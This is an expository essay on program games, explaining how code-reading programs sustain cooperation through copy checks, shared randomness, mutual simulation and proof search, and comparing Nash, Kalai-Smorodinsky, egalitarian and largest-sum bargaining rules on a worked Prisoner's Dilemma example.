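# How programs that read each other's code can settle on a fair joint outcome: fairness rules and outside options

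## What do programs that can read each other's code still have to agree on?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code as input and then chooses an action for its player. Game theorists study these games because they make cooperation stable where the usual analysis predicts that self-interested players will not cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, list smart contracts, transparent institutions and AI agents with readable code among what the model could describe.

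Programs that can read each other's code can enforce almost any bargain that leaves both players better off than a fight would. But the players must still settle on the same bargain, and they will push for different ones if they rank the possible bargains differently. The outcome depends on what counts as a fair division and on what each player would get without an agreement.

### Payoffs, and an example

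A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff (or utility) is a number that measures how much the player likes the result. When the result depends on chance, the player cares about expected utility, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin toss between payoffs of 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the player is indifferent between the toss and a sure 5.

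Payoffs of this kind have no natural unit or zero. Doubling all of one player's payoffs, or adding seven to each, doesn't change how that player ranks outcomes and lotteries over them. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, treat two games as equivalent when relabelling the actions and rescaling or shifting each player's payoffs turns one game into the other. So if two players both get 3, we can't yet tell whether they are equally well off.

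Take two players, Row and Column, who can each cooperate or defect. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 10, 0 | 2, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row either way, which means it strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Column, who gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting if Row cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Row defects. Both therefore defect, and the payoffs are (2,1). Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet both players prefer (3,3), the payoffs when both cooperate. The game is a lopsided version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

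The pair (2,1) also gives the players' minimax values, 2 for Row and 1 for Column. A player's minimax value is the lowest expected payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. The worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best response is to defect too, which gets it 2. The worst Row can do to Column is also to defect, which leaves Column with 1. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least its minimax value. No player who understood the game would agree to less.

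An outcome is efficient when no player can do better without another doing worse. Mutual cooperation, which pays (3,3), is not efficient because both players do better with a lottery. If Row defects while Column cooperates with probability 0.35, and Row cooperates while Column defects with probability 0.65, then Row expects 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 and Column expects 0.65 × 5 = 3.25. Varying the probability gives every point on the straight line between (10,0) and (0,5). If x is Row's payoff and y is Column's, the points on that line satisfy x + 2y = 10. Mutual cooperation gives 3 + 6 = 9 and mutual defection gives 2 + 2 = 4, so any lottery that puts weight on either of them gives less than 10, and the efficient payoffs are exactly the points on the line.

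For such a lottery, the players need a joint distribution (a probability for each combination of actions) in which their actions are correlated. If each player tossed a private coin instead, the two would sometimes both cooperate and sometimes both defect, and lose part of the gain.

### A program that cooperates with its copy

None of this helps in the bare game, because Row can promise to take part in the lottery but does better by defecting when the time comes. Conditional promises ("I will cooperate if you do") run into a logical difficulty when the players move at the same time. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and both promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. This problem disappears if each commitment depends on the text of the other rather than on the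 resulting action. A shop's advertisement must then name one price for each advertisement the competitor might print.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from the observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare. He considered a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces this program to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, followed by Rubinstein in 1998. It has several names, most commonly CliqueBot.

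If Row and Column both submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and the payoffs are (3,3). If Row submits any other program, whatever it does, the comparison fails, so Column's program defects and Row gets at most 2. If Column deviates instead, it gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program alone. The table still includes Row's temptation payoff of 10, but Row can't get it because Column's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

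Tennenholtz's definition is Nash equilibrium applied to the choice of programs. Programs that never stop running would cause problems, so Tennenholtz uses a programming language that has no loops. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game (one in which nobody randomises) remains a program equilibrium, since the players can submit programs that ignore their input. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also stable against each other, with payoffs of (2,1).

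The copy-checking program also defects against programs that behave the same way but are written differently. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy that differs only by a comment in the code. If two programmers came up with the idea independently, their programs would almost certainly defect against each other. Later programs avoid this problem by proving facts about each other's behaviour or by running each other as simulations, and Oesterheld shows that several of these designs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when the two players choose different ones.

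### Almost everything is stable

A copy-checking program can sustain outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Instead of cooperating with a copy of itself, it can carry out its player's part in any plan that assigns each player a part. Instead of defecting against any other program, it can do whatever holds the other player to its minimax value. If both players submit this program, they carry out the plan. A player who submits anything else gets at most its minimax value, so the plan is stable as long as it gives each player at least that much.

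No outcome below that level can be stable. In the example, a program that always defects gets Row at least 2 and Column at least 1 against any program, so a player whose program earned less would switch to it.

Together these two arguments give what game theorists call a folk theorem, after similar results for games that the same players repeat many times. A payoff pair can result from a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible, meaning that some plan produces it, and individually rational. Tennenholtz proved this for players who randomise independently of each other. That version reaches none of the efficient bargains in the example, because independent randomising always leaves some chance that both players cooperate or both defect, except at the two ends of the line, where one player gets 0 and the result is not individually rational. Kalai and colleagues proved a version for two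 players that also covers correlated plans. With shared randomness, a random draw that both programs can read and neither can bias, the programs can reach the whole line except the stretches that would give Row less than 2 or Column less than 1.

What remains is every efficient point with Row between 2 and 8. Some of them:

| Probability that Row defects and Column cooperates (otherwise the reverse) | Row expects | Column expects |
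|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 33⅓% | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |
| 35% | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 1 |

Each line of this table is a program equilibrium, and none wastes any of the gain from cooperating. They range from Column taking the whole gain, which leaves Row with the 2 that Row could have had anyway, to Row taking it all.

### Choosing one

Efficiency cannot determine which outcome the programs should choose, because every candidate is efficient, and stability cannot determine it either. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call games like this bargaining problems because they have several efficient payoff profiles and the players' preferences over them conflict. The copy-checking program seems to be enough in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma only because everybody has the same cooperative outcome in mind.

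Players who don't agree on which outcome to aim for can lose the benefit of using programs. Suppose Row submits a copy-checking program built around the 80% lottery and Column submits one built around the 20% lottery. Each program would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself, but the two don't match, so both defect and the players get (2,1), the same payoffs they would have had without programs. Programs that compared meaning instead of exact text would not help, because the players chose different lotteries.

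DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a case in which the programs do more than compare copies. Two people send software assistants to agree on a meeting time. One slot gives payoffs of (3,1), another gives (1,3), a third gives (1,1), and both people get 0 if the programs don't agree. Each person suspects that the other will submit a flexible program, which proposes its owner's favourite slot but accepts the opposite slot if the other program can only ever name that one. The best reply to a flexible program is a completely rigid one, so both people submit rigid programs and the meeting never happens. The programs could read each other perfectly well, but the players had chosen them based on mistaken beliefs about each other, and neither program could adjust after reading the other's code.

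Talking first could help the players agree. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two picking the same contract in silence, but fairly likely that they will do so after a conversation, even a non-binding one. That is plausible for people who mainly want the sale to go through. Conversation removes the risk that two players who want the same thing miss each other by accident. But it does not settle which lottery Row and Column should name, and a player who expects the other to give way has a reason to keep naming its favourite. Kalai and colleagues also mention offering only commitments that lead to "fair" outcomes, which requires somebody to have decided what is fair.

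Symmetry can single out one equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be worse for everyone than another available outcome, and many games are not symmetric, including the example of Row and Column. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two countries that both want the same desert. If both send troops, each gets −3; if only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0; if neither does, each gets 1. Since the countries are in identical positions, one might expect them to play the only equilibrium that treats them identically. In that equilibrium, each country sends troops with probability 1/4, so they go to war one time in sixteen and each expects a payoff of 0.75, less than the 1 they would get if both held back. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that there is no widely accepted procedure for choosing among equilibria, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) goes further, calling the problem "unsolved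 and arguably unsolvable". That judgement is about games in general, so a particular group of players, or the people who write their programs, can still adopt a procedure of their own.

Such a procedure needs a bargaining rule, a function that takes the feasible payoffs and a starting point and returns one agreed payoff for each player. The obvious candidate, equal payoffs, picks (3⅓, 3⅓) in the example. Doubling Column's payoffs changes nothing about what Column prefers, but the stable efficient outcomes then run from (2,8) to (8,2), and equal payoffs picks (5,5), or (5, 2.5) in the old units. Row's payoff rises from 3⅓ to 5 just because Column's payoffs are written in different units. Anyone defending equal payoffs therefore has to explain why Row's unit and Column's unit measure the same thing. Without that explanation, the procedure needs a rule that ignores the units.

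The disagreement point matters just as much. This is the pair of payoffs from which the rule measures the players' gains, usually the payoffs they expect if they reach no agreement. One rule that does ignore the units in this example picks the midpoint of the part of the line where both players do at least as well as at the disagreement point. If disagreement means mutual defection, at (2,1), Row's payoff can lie anywhere from 2 to 8 and the midpoint is (5, 2.5). If the players would otherwise have submitted the plain copy-checking program, which leads to mutual cooperation and pays (3,3), Row's payoff can only lie between 3 and 4, and the same rule picks (3.5, 3.25). Row therefore prefers mutual defection as the disagreement point and Column prefers mutual cooperation, so two players who accept the same rule can still submit programs that do not match.

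## How can separately written programs carry out one joint distribution?

### Why separate coin tosses are not enough

Suppose Row and Column want an even lottery between the two outcomes in which one defects and the other cooperates. The payoffs in those outcomes are (10, 0) and (0, 5), so the lottery's average payoff is (5, 2.5). If each program tosses its own coin instead, each still defects half the time, but all four cells of the payoff table are equally likely and the average drops to (3.75, 2.25).

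Other probabilities reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. If Row defects with probability p and Column independently defects with probability q, Row's payoff plus twice Column's falls short of the efficient total of 10 by (1 − p)(1 − q) + 6pq. If Row is to get 5, the best independent plan has Column always cooperate and Row defect with probability 2/7, which leaves Column with about 2.14 instead of 2.5.

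The gap can be larger, as in a game Kalai and colleagues describe between a trend setter and a copier, who can each relinquish a prize or fight for it in one of two styles. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. If both fight, the copier gets 3 and the trend setter gets 1 when their styles match, and the reverse when they differ. If they randomise independently, the most they can both get is 3⅛ each on average. If they use a shared coin toss to decide who relinquishes, they average 5 each.

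### Two ways to share a random draw

The simplest device is a public random number r between 0 and 1 that is revealed after both players have submitted their programs. For the lottery in which Row defects 35% of the time, both programs specify that Row defects and Column cooperates if r is below 0.35, and that they do the reverse otherwise. With more than two outcomes, each outcome gets a part of the interval whose length equals its probability.

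Both programs must use the same rule for turning the shared random number r into an outcome, because agreeing on the probabilities is not enough. Suppose both name the even lottery, but each program makes its own player defect when r is below 0.5 and cooperate when it is above. Then low draws make both defect, high draws make both cooperate, and the average payoffs are (2.5, 2). Kalai and colleagues therefore assume that all players know in advance which numbers stand for which outcomes.

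The programs also have to be fixed before the draw, because the lottery is attractive only to players who don't yet know the result. Every draw leaves one player with 0, which is less than that player could get by always defecting. A player who saw a bad draw before submitting would submit a program that always defects.

Players who have no public source of randomness they trust can make one together. Kalai and colleagues use a jointly controlled lottery, an older idea from cryptography and the theory of repeated games. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 19 at random and writes it into its program. Both programs add the two numbers, divide by 20 and take the remainder. If the remainder is 0 to 6, Row defects and Column cooperates. If it is 7 to 19, they do the reverse, so the first outcome has probability 7/20, or 35%. For example, if Row writes 13 and Column writes 11, the sum is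 24 and the remainder is 4, so Row defects and Column cooperates.

Column can't improve its odds by choosing its number cleverly. Whatever it writes, Row's twenty equally likely numbers lead to twenty different remainders, so every remainder is still equally likely. The same holds for Row if Column picks at random. Each player can therefore keep the remainders equally likely by picking its own number at random, without trusting the other to do so.

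This requires each player to choose its number without seeing the other's, because a player who submitted second could read the first number and pick one that wins. Sealed envelopes would solve this, and Kalai and colleagues also suggest a cryptographic substitute for a lottery with two outcomes. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else can tell which, but the player who built the number can easily show its factors later. The result depends on whether the two players chose the same number of factors.

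The plain copy check from the previous section would reject this arrangement because the two files contain different random numbers. So the programs have to compare only the part of the code that names the distribution and the rule for reading it.

### What the first folk theorems cover

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only outcomes that players can reach by randomising independently, because he considers only equilibria in which each player submits a definite program rather than picking one at random. Such a program can output a probability for each action and leave the action to be drawn later, but the two players' draws are independent. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) replaced Tennenholtz's loop-free language with general programs and made payoffs shrink as the programs take longer to run.

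Kalai and colleagues get correlation by having each player randomize earlier, when choosing what to submit. Their "commitment devices" are simplified programs, each containing a joint distribution, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices contain the same distribution, they add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as the shared draw. Otherwise, each plays its fallback. For any finite two-player game, one set of such devices is enough to reach every individually rational payoff pair that some joint distribution produces.

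That exact result requires infinitely many devices in most games, including Row and Column's. A finite set is enough if the players accept probabilities in steps of 1/n. For example, steps of 1/20 allow 35% but not 33⅓%, a difference few players would mind.

When the harshest punishment is random, it can fail if the other player's device reads which action was drawn. The trend setter can hold the copier to 2 by choosing a style at random, but if the copier's device could read that choice, the copier would match it and get 3. Kalai and colleagues prevent this by excluding devices that react to the other's fallback action. Row and Column don't have this problem because each punishes by defecting, which works even if the other knows.

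The theorem also holds when each player can choose to play the original game without committing. For every action there is a neutral device that always plays it, and the other player's devices respond the same way to every neutral device. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one, or go without. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. A spouse who goes without can be cooperative or aggressive, but the other side's lawyer sees only that there is no lawyer and acts aggressively. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, even though neither has to hire a lawyer. The right to abstain doesn't shrink the set of reachable payoffs, because a player who abstains meets the same punishment as one who names a different distribution.

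### Obeying a recommendation, and being punished for disobeying

Game theory had a way to correlate actions long before program games. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The players then act freely, so each must want to follow its instruction. Write γ(a, b) for the probability that the device tells a player to do a and the other to do b, and u(a, b) for the first player's payoff. For every instruction a and every alternative a′, the condition is

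Σ γ(a, b) [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other player's actions b.

The even lottery fails this test. If Row is told to cooperate, Row can infer that Column will defect, so Row gets 0 by obeying and 2 by defecting. Since defecting strictly dominates cooperating for both players, the only correlated equilibrium in this game is mutual defection. Correlated equilibrium is more useful when each outcome in the lottery is already stable. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, two parents dispute custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, they get 3 and 2 respectively. If both insist or both yield, they both get 0. When a public coin flip decides who insists, each parent gets 2.5 on average, and neither wants to disobey the result.

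In a program game, the test applies once to each player's whole expected payoff instead of once to each instruction:

Σ γ(a, b) u(a, b) ≥ the player's minimax value,

with the sum now running over all combinations of actions. Row passes with 5 against 2, and Column with 2.5 against 1. Row would still like to defect when the draw tells it to cooperate, but it can do so only by submitting a different program, and Column's program would read that program and defect in every draw.

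Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, trace the difference between Nash and correlated equilibrium to what players believe. In both, each player does what it thinks best given probabilities that all players share. If a player's beliefs about the others are independent of its own strategy, the result is a Nash equilibrium; otherwise it is a correlated equilibrium. So an instruction from Aumann's device gives Row evidence about what Column will do, but Row can't change Column's action by disobeying, as it could in a program game.

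### Programs that run each other

Everything so far assumes that the players write the relevant part of their code identically. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing code may be impractical and that players may write incompatible implementations. One answer is for each program to consider what the other does, however it is written.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other player's program against itself and copies the result. If two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on until one cooperates without running another simulation. With ε at 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. Each program in the chain then copies the cooperation, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit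 for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

In the running example, though, this program fails. Suppose Column submits it and Row submits a program that cooperates 90% of the time and otherwise defects. Column's program runs Row's once and copies the result, so it defects about one time in ten. But the simulated toss and the real toss are separate, so Column usually cooperates when Row really defects. With a very small ε, Row gets about 3.35, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Each unit of probability that Row moves to defecting gains it about 7 and loses it about 3, so no choice of ε fixes this. A copy check would have caught Row at once, because it punishes a changed text even when the program's next action is to cooperate.

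Cooper and colleagues solve this problem with shared randomness. Their programs all read the same sequence of random numbers and count how many come before the first one below ε. That count is the program's round in an imaginary repeated game. In round zero, a program acts immediately. In a later round, it first simulates all the programs in the earlier rounds, by feeding them the same sequence with its beginning cut off, and then reacts to the history of play. A simulated program cannot detect whether its round is the real one.

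For the even lottery, each program could follow the shared draw until some program deviates, and defect from then on. Suppose the draw calls for Row to cooperate. Defecting gains Row 2 if this is the real round, which has probability ε. Otherwise the real round comes later, and Row gets 2 there instead of an expected 5. Row therefore gains nothing on average by defecting if 2ε ≤ 3(1 − ε), which means ε can be at most 0.6. The same limit holds for Column. Row could still try to use a private coin flip to hide its defections. Cooper and colleagues therefore have the simulation return a special mark whenever the simulated program uses private randomness, and the other programs can punish any program that triggers it.

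They prove that these programs can reach any payoffs that a joint distribution can produce, for any number of players, provided each player gets strictly more than its minimax value. Among the efficient bargains in the example, this condition excludes only the two extremes, (2,4) and (8,1). The programs stop with probability one, but if ε is below 1/2, the number of simulations grows so quickly that the expected running time is infinite. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected time finite.

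Without shared randomness, simulation achieves less. Cooper and colleagues show that their programs then reach all of Tennenholtz's payoffs (again with each player strictly above its minimax value) when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Payoffs in the Row and Column game don't have this form, and Cooper and colleagues' general condition implies that these programs can't sustain even mutual cooperation there, for the reason Row's 10% program illustrates.

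More simulations can sometimes help. In a trust game that Cooper and colleagues describe, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player can then take everything or return $4 and keep $2. Suppose the second player's program takes everything with a small probability q. If the first player's program simulates it once before deciding, the second player gains about 4q on average from the extra money and loses only about 2q from being caught. If the first program instead runs the second twice, independently, and sends the money only if both runs are fair, the chance of getting caught roughly doubles and the second player no longer gains from being greedy. This works because the second program simulates nothing, so the process always stops. But Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs relying on simulation alone cannot reach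 every payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness, and they leave open exactly which payoffs are possible.

### Programs that prove things about each other

A program can also search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. Löb's theorem implies that two copies of this program cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the claim that the program cooperates with its copy. If P is provable, the program finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. The system can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate.

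In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) built a general framework for programs of this kind with no limit on the length of the proofs, but real programs have to stop searching at some point. Critch has proved that the basic program still cooperates with its copy when the search limit is large enough. However, according to a 2021 note on the 2014 paper, bounded versions of the paper's results had yet to be proved. Cooper and colleagues also object that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its behavior.

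Proof search does handle Row's 10% program. Column's program can't prove that a program that sometimes defects will cooperate, so it defects every time.

Oesterheld's 2022 note tests whether programs built on these different ideas cooperate with each other, using the simulating program and three that search for proofs. The first of the three is the program just described. The second looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. The third, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects, which lets it exploit programs that cooperate with everybody. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting the other and 0 for being exploited, every pair of these four programs cooperates and is in equilibrium. This works for the simulating program because it almost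 always does what its opponent does, so facing it is much like facing a copy.

The simulating program's ε must be at most 2/3, because above that a program does better by defecting against it. PrudentBot must also allow for the simulating program sometimes cooperating with a program that always defects. If ε is 5%, PrudentBot can require proof that the simulating program defects against such a program with a probability of at least 95%, but no higher. If it requires 99%, it defects against the simulating program, which then defects 95% of the time.

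Small changes in design can still break cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues study a program with the opposite default, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though its default is to cooperate. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns it into the standard proof-searching program, and since copies of the standard program cooperate with each other, copies of this one must defect. When it plays against the standard program, it cooperates and the standard program defects. Duclaux and colleagues also identify pairs of programs whose outcome nobody knows. If a program cooperates only because its own search found no proof, the other program needs a proof that the search fails, and whether that proof is short enough to find depends on an open problem in logic.

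All these compatibility results concern cooperating or defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When two programs prefer different lotteries, there is no single obvious action for each to imitate or to prove the other will take. The programs could detect the disagreement by running each other on the same shared draw, but one that punishes every departure from its own lottery would treat a program that was merely designed differently as a cheater.

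### When the code is only partly visible

Players may see only part of each other's code, or may know a program only from its behavior in tests. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each possible program, and it depends on which program the opponent submitted. At one extreme it identifies that program exactly, and at the other it is the same whatever the opponent submits.

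Their main formal result concerns what they call undetectable deviations. A player has these if, for any program it submits and any belief that program receives, the player could substitute another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, and each submits one definite program, the only equilibrium outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. For Row and Column, that means mutual defection. If they were cooperating, Row could switch to a program that looks identical but defects, and get 10 instead of 3. So seeing much of the other's code doesn't help if the visible part doesn't constrain what the program does. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box tests, where a program can behave well on every test input and differently on all the others.

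The experiments used a library of eight programs playing a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting the other program and −1 for being exploited. Each program received a signal about its opponent's identity, based either on how similarly programs behave or on how similar their code is. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Each program also had a caution level, the minimum probability it must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

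| Caution level | Transparency at which full cooperation first becomes an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 with behavioural signals, 0.07 with code-based signals |
| 0.8 | 0.48 with behavioural signals |
| 1 | 1 with either kind |

With a caution level of 0.8 and behavioural signals, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative one appeared at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Below it, nearly all settled on mutual defection, and the rest, in a few narrow ranges, cycled without settling.

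The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs and depend on an assumption about two pairs whose outcome is unknown. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears and still wins out at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that more transparency always helps, since a more informative signal also changes every program's input and might change what it does. The programs in the library choose only between cooperating and defecting, so the experiments don't measure how much of each other's code Row and Column would need to see to sustain a lottery.

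## Which rules pick a fair distribution once the disagreement point is fixed?

Suppose Row and Column accept that they will both defect if they make no deal. The disagreement point is then (2,1), and in a deal with payoffs (x, y), Row gains x − 2 and Column gains y − 1. On the line of efficient lotteries, where x + 2y = 10, Row's gain plus twice Column's gain is always 6. So Row can gain at most 6 and Column at most 3.

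Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, chose the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, chose the efficient deal in which gains are proportional to the most each player could have gained. The egalitarian rule gives both players the same gain. A fourth rule picks the deal with the largest sum of payoffs among those that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

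| Rule | Payoffs | Probability that Row defects and Column cooperates (otherwise the reverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5, 2.5) | 50% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (5, 2.5) | 50% |
| Egalitarian | (4, 3) | 40% |
| Largest sum | (8, 1) | 80% |

### The largest product of gains

The Nash rule maximises (x − 2)(y − 1). The product is 4.5 at (5, 2.5), 4 at (4,3) and 0 at (8,1).

Multiplying two people's gains amounts to comparing percentage changes. For small changes, the product rises whenever one player's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine objects to barter and no money. In his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. If they left the ball out of the trade, the gains would be 14 and 4. Including the ball lowers Bill's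 gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter, so the solution includes it.

Nash did not assume the product. He derived it from four conditions on the rule:

- Efficiency: it never picks an outcome if both players could do better.
- Symmetry: if swapping the players leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: rescaling or shifting one player's payoffs doesn't change which outcome it picks.
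- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if it picks an outcome from a large set, it also picks that outcome from any smaller set that still contains it, given the same disagreement point.

Efficiency follows from each player wanting as much as it can get, and Nash interprets symmetry as equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance holds because the units of utility are arbitrary. Nash justifies the last condition by arguing that if two people would agree on a fair bargain from the larger set, and the smaller set contains that bargain, they should also be willing to rule out everything outside the smaller set. They then face only the smaller set, and the same bargain is still fair.

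The proof rescales each player's gains so that the deal with the largest product gives each player a gain of 1. In the example, dividing Row's gains by 3 and Column's by 1.5 turns the deal at (5, 2.5) into gains of (1,1), and the efficient line becomes the line where the two gains add up to 2. In any problem rescaled this way, no feasible pair of gains can add up to more than 2, because otherwise some mixture of that pair with (1,1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose edge is that line. Efficiency and symmetry require choosing (1,1) from the larger set, and independence then requires the same choice from the original set. In these units, the Nash deal gives both equal gains and the largest total.

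Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise between agents who cannot communicate, notes that without symmetry, the other conditions allow a whole family of rules. Each rule raises the two gains to fixed powers before multiplying them. If Row's power is α and Column's is 1 − α, Row gains 6α in the example, so varying α between 0 and 1 can produce any division in which both players gain.

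Treutlein also describes a model of haggling that supports the Nash rule. The players take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is some chance that talks break down for good. Each player offers the other just enough that rejecting the offer would gain nothing. With a 10% chance of breakdown, Row proposes (5.16, 2.42) if it goes first, and Column proposes (4.84, 2.58) if it does. With a 1% chance, both proposals are within 0.02 of (5, 2.5). People who write programs might reasonably aim for the result that haggling would have produced, even though programs submitted at the same time don't haggle.

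### Gains in proportion to the best case

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

(x − 2)/6 = (y − 1)/3.

In the example the fraction is one half. Kalai and Smorodinsky keep efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition. Under this condition, Column must not end up with less if Row's best possible payoff stays the same and, for every payoff Row might demand, the most Column could get at the same time does not fall.

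The Nash rule can leave a player worse off when that player's options improve. Suppose two players get 0 without a deal and can randomize among the outcomes (100,0), (0,100) and (75,75). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both pick (75,75). Now add the outcome (100,70). For any payoff to the first player, the second player can now get at least as much as before, but the Nash rule moves to (100,70), so the second player drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both players about 76.9. People who think better options shouldn't hurt the player who has them have a reason to prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

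In the example of Row and Column, the two rules give the same outcome. If we measure each player's gain as a fraction of its maximum, the efficient line runs straight from (1,0) to (0,1), and the feasible set is unchanged when the players are swapped. Symmetry and efficiency then require the midpoint, and scale invariance lets us convert it back to (5, 2.5) in the original units. The same argument works on any straight frontier that connects the two players' best individually rational outcomes, so every rule that satisfies the three shared conditions must select the midpoint, whatever its fourth condition is.

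On a curved frontier, the rules can pick different outcomes, though the differences are sometimes small. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice's utility equals the total spent on her goals. Bob's returns diminish, so he gets √(2r) from each person who spends r units on his goals. If both spend everything on their own goals, the payoffs are (10, 3.16). In Treutlein's Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals.

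| Rule | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 11.30 | 3.85 |
| Egalitarian | 10.89 | 4.05 |
| Largest sum | 12.50 | 3.16 |

Treutlein prefers the Nash rule partly because people who have never spoken to each other are more likely to think of it. It is simple and several arguments lead to it, so it could serve as a focal point, an option that players choose because they expect each other to choose it. He found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its rival, though he admits that Nash's fame and head start could explain some of this.

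### Equal gains and the largest sum

The egalitarian rule raises both players' payoffs from the disagreement point by the same amount, as far as is feasible. Row and Column each gain 2, which gives (4,3). Its defenders argue that neither player could have gained anything without the other, so neither has a claim to more of the gain.

The egalitarian rule is not scale invariant, because the players' gains can be compared only if they are measured in the same units. But it satisfies a stronger kind of monotonicity, in which nobody does worse when more outcomes become available. In 1977 Ehud Kalai showed that, if players can always throw payoff away, it is the only symmetric rule with this property that never picks an outcome when another available outcome would make both players better off.

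The largest-sum rule also requires both players' payoffs to be in the same units. Since x + 2y = 10 on the efficient line, the total x + y is 10 − y, which grows as Column's payoff y shrinks. On its own, the rule would pick (10,0), which Column would refuse. If each player must get at least its disagreement payoff, the rule picks (8,1).

The simplest argument for adding up payoffs is that somebody equally likely to be Row or Column would expect 4.5 from (8,1), 3.75 from (5, 2.5) and 3.5 from (4,3), and so would prefer the outcome with the largest sum. A theorem by Harsanyi, which Treutlein uses, gives a more formal reason. If the players rank outcomes by a single compromise utility function, and that function ranks one outcome at least as high as another whenever every player does, then it must be a weighted sum of the players' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it supports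 x + 5y just as well as x + y.

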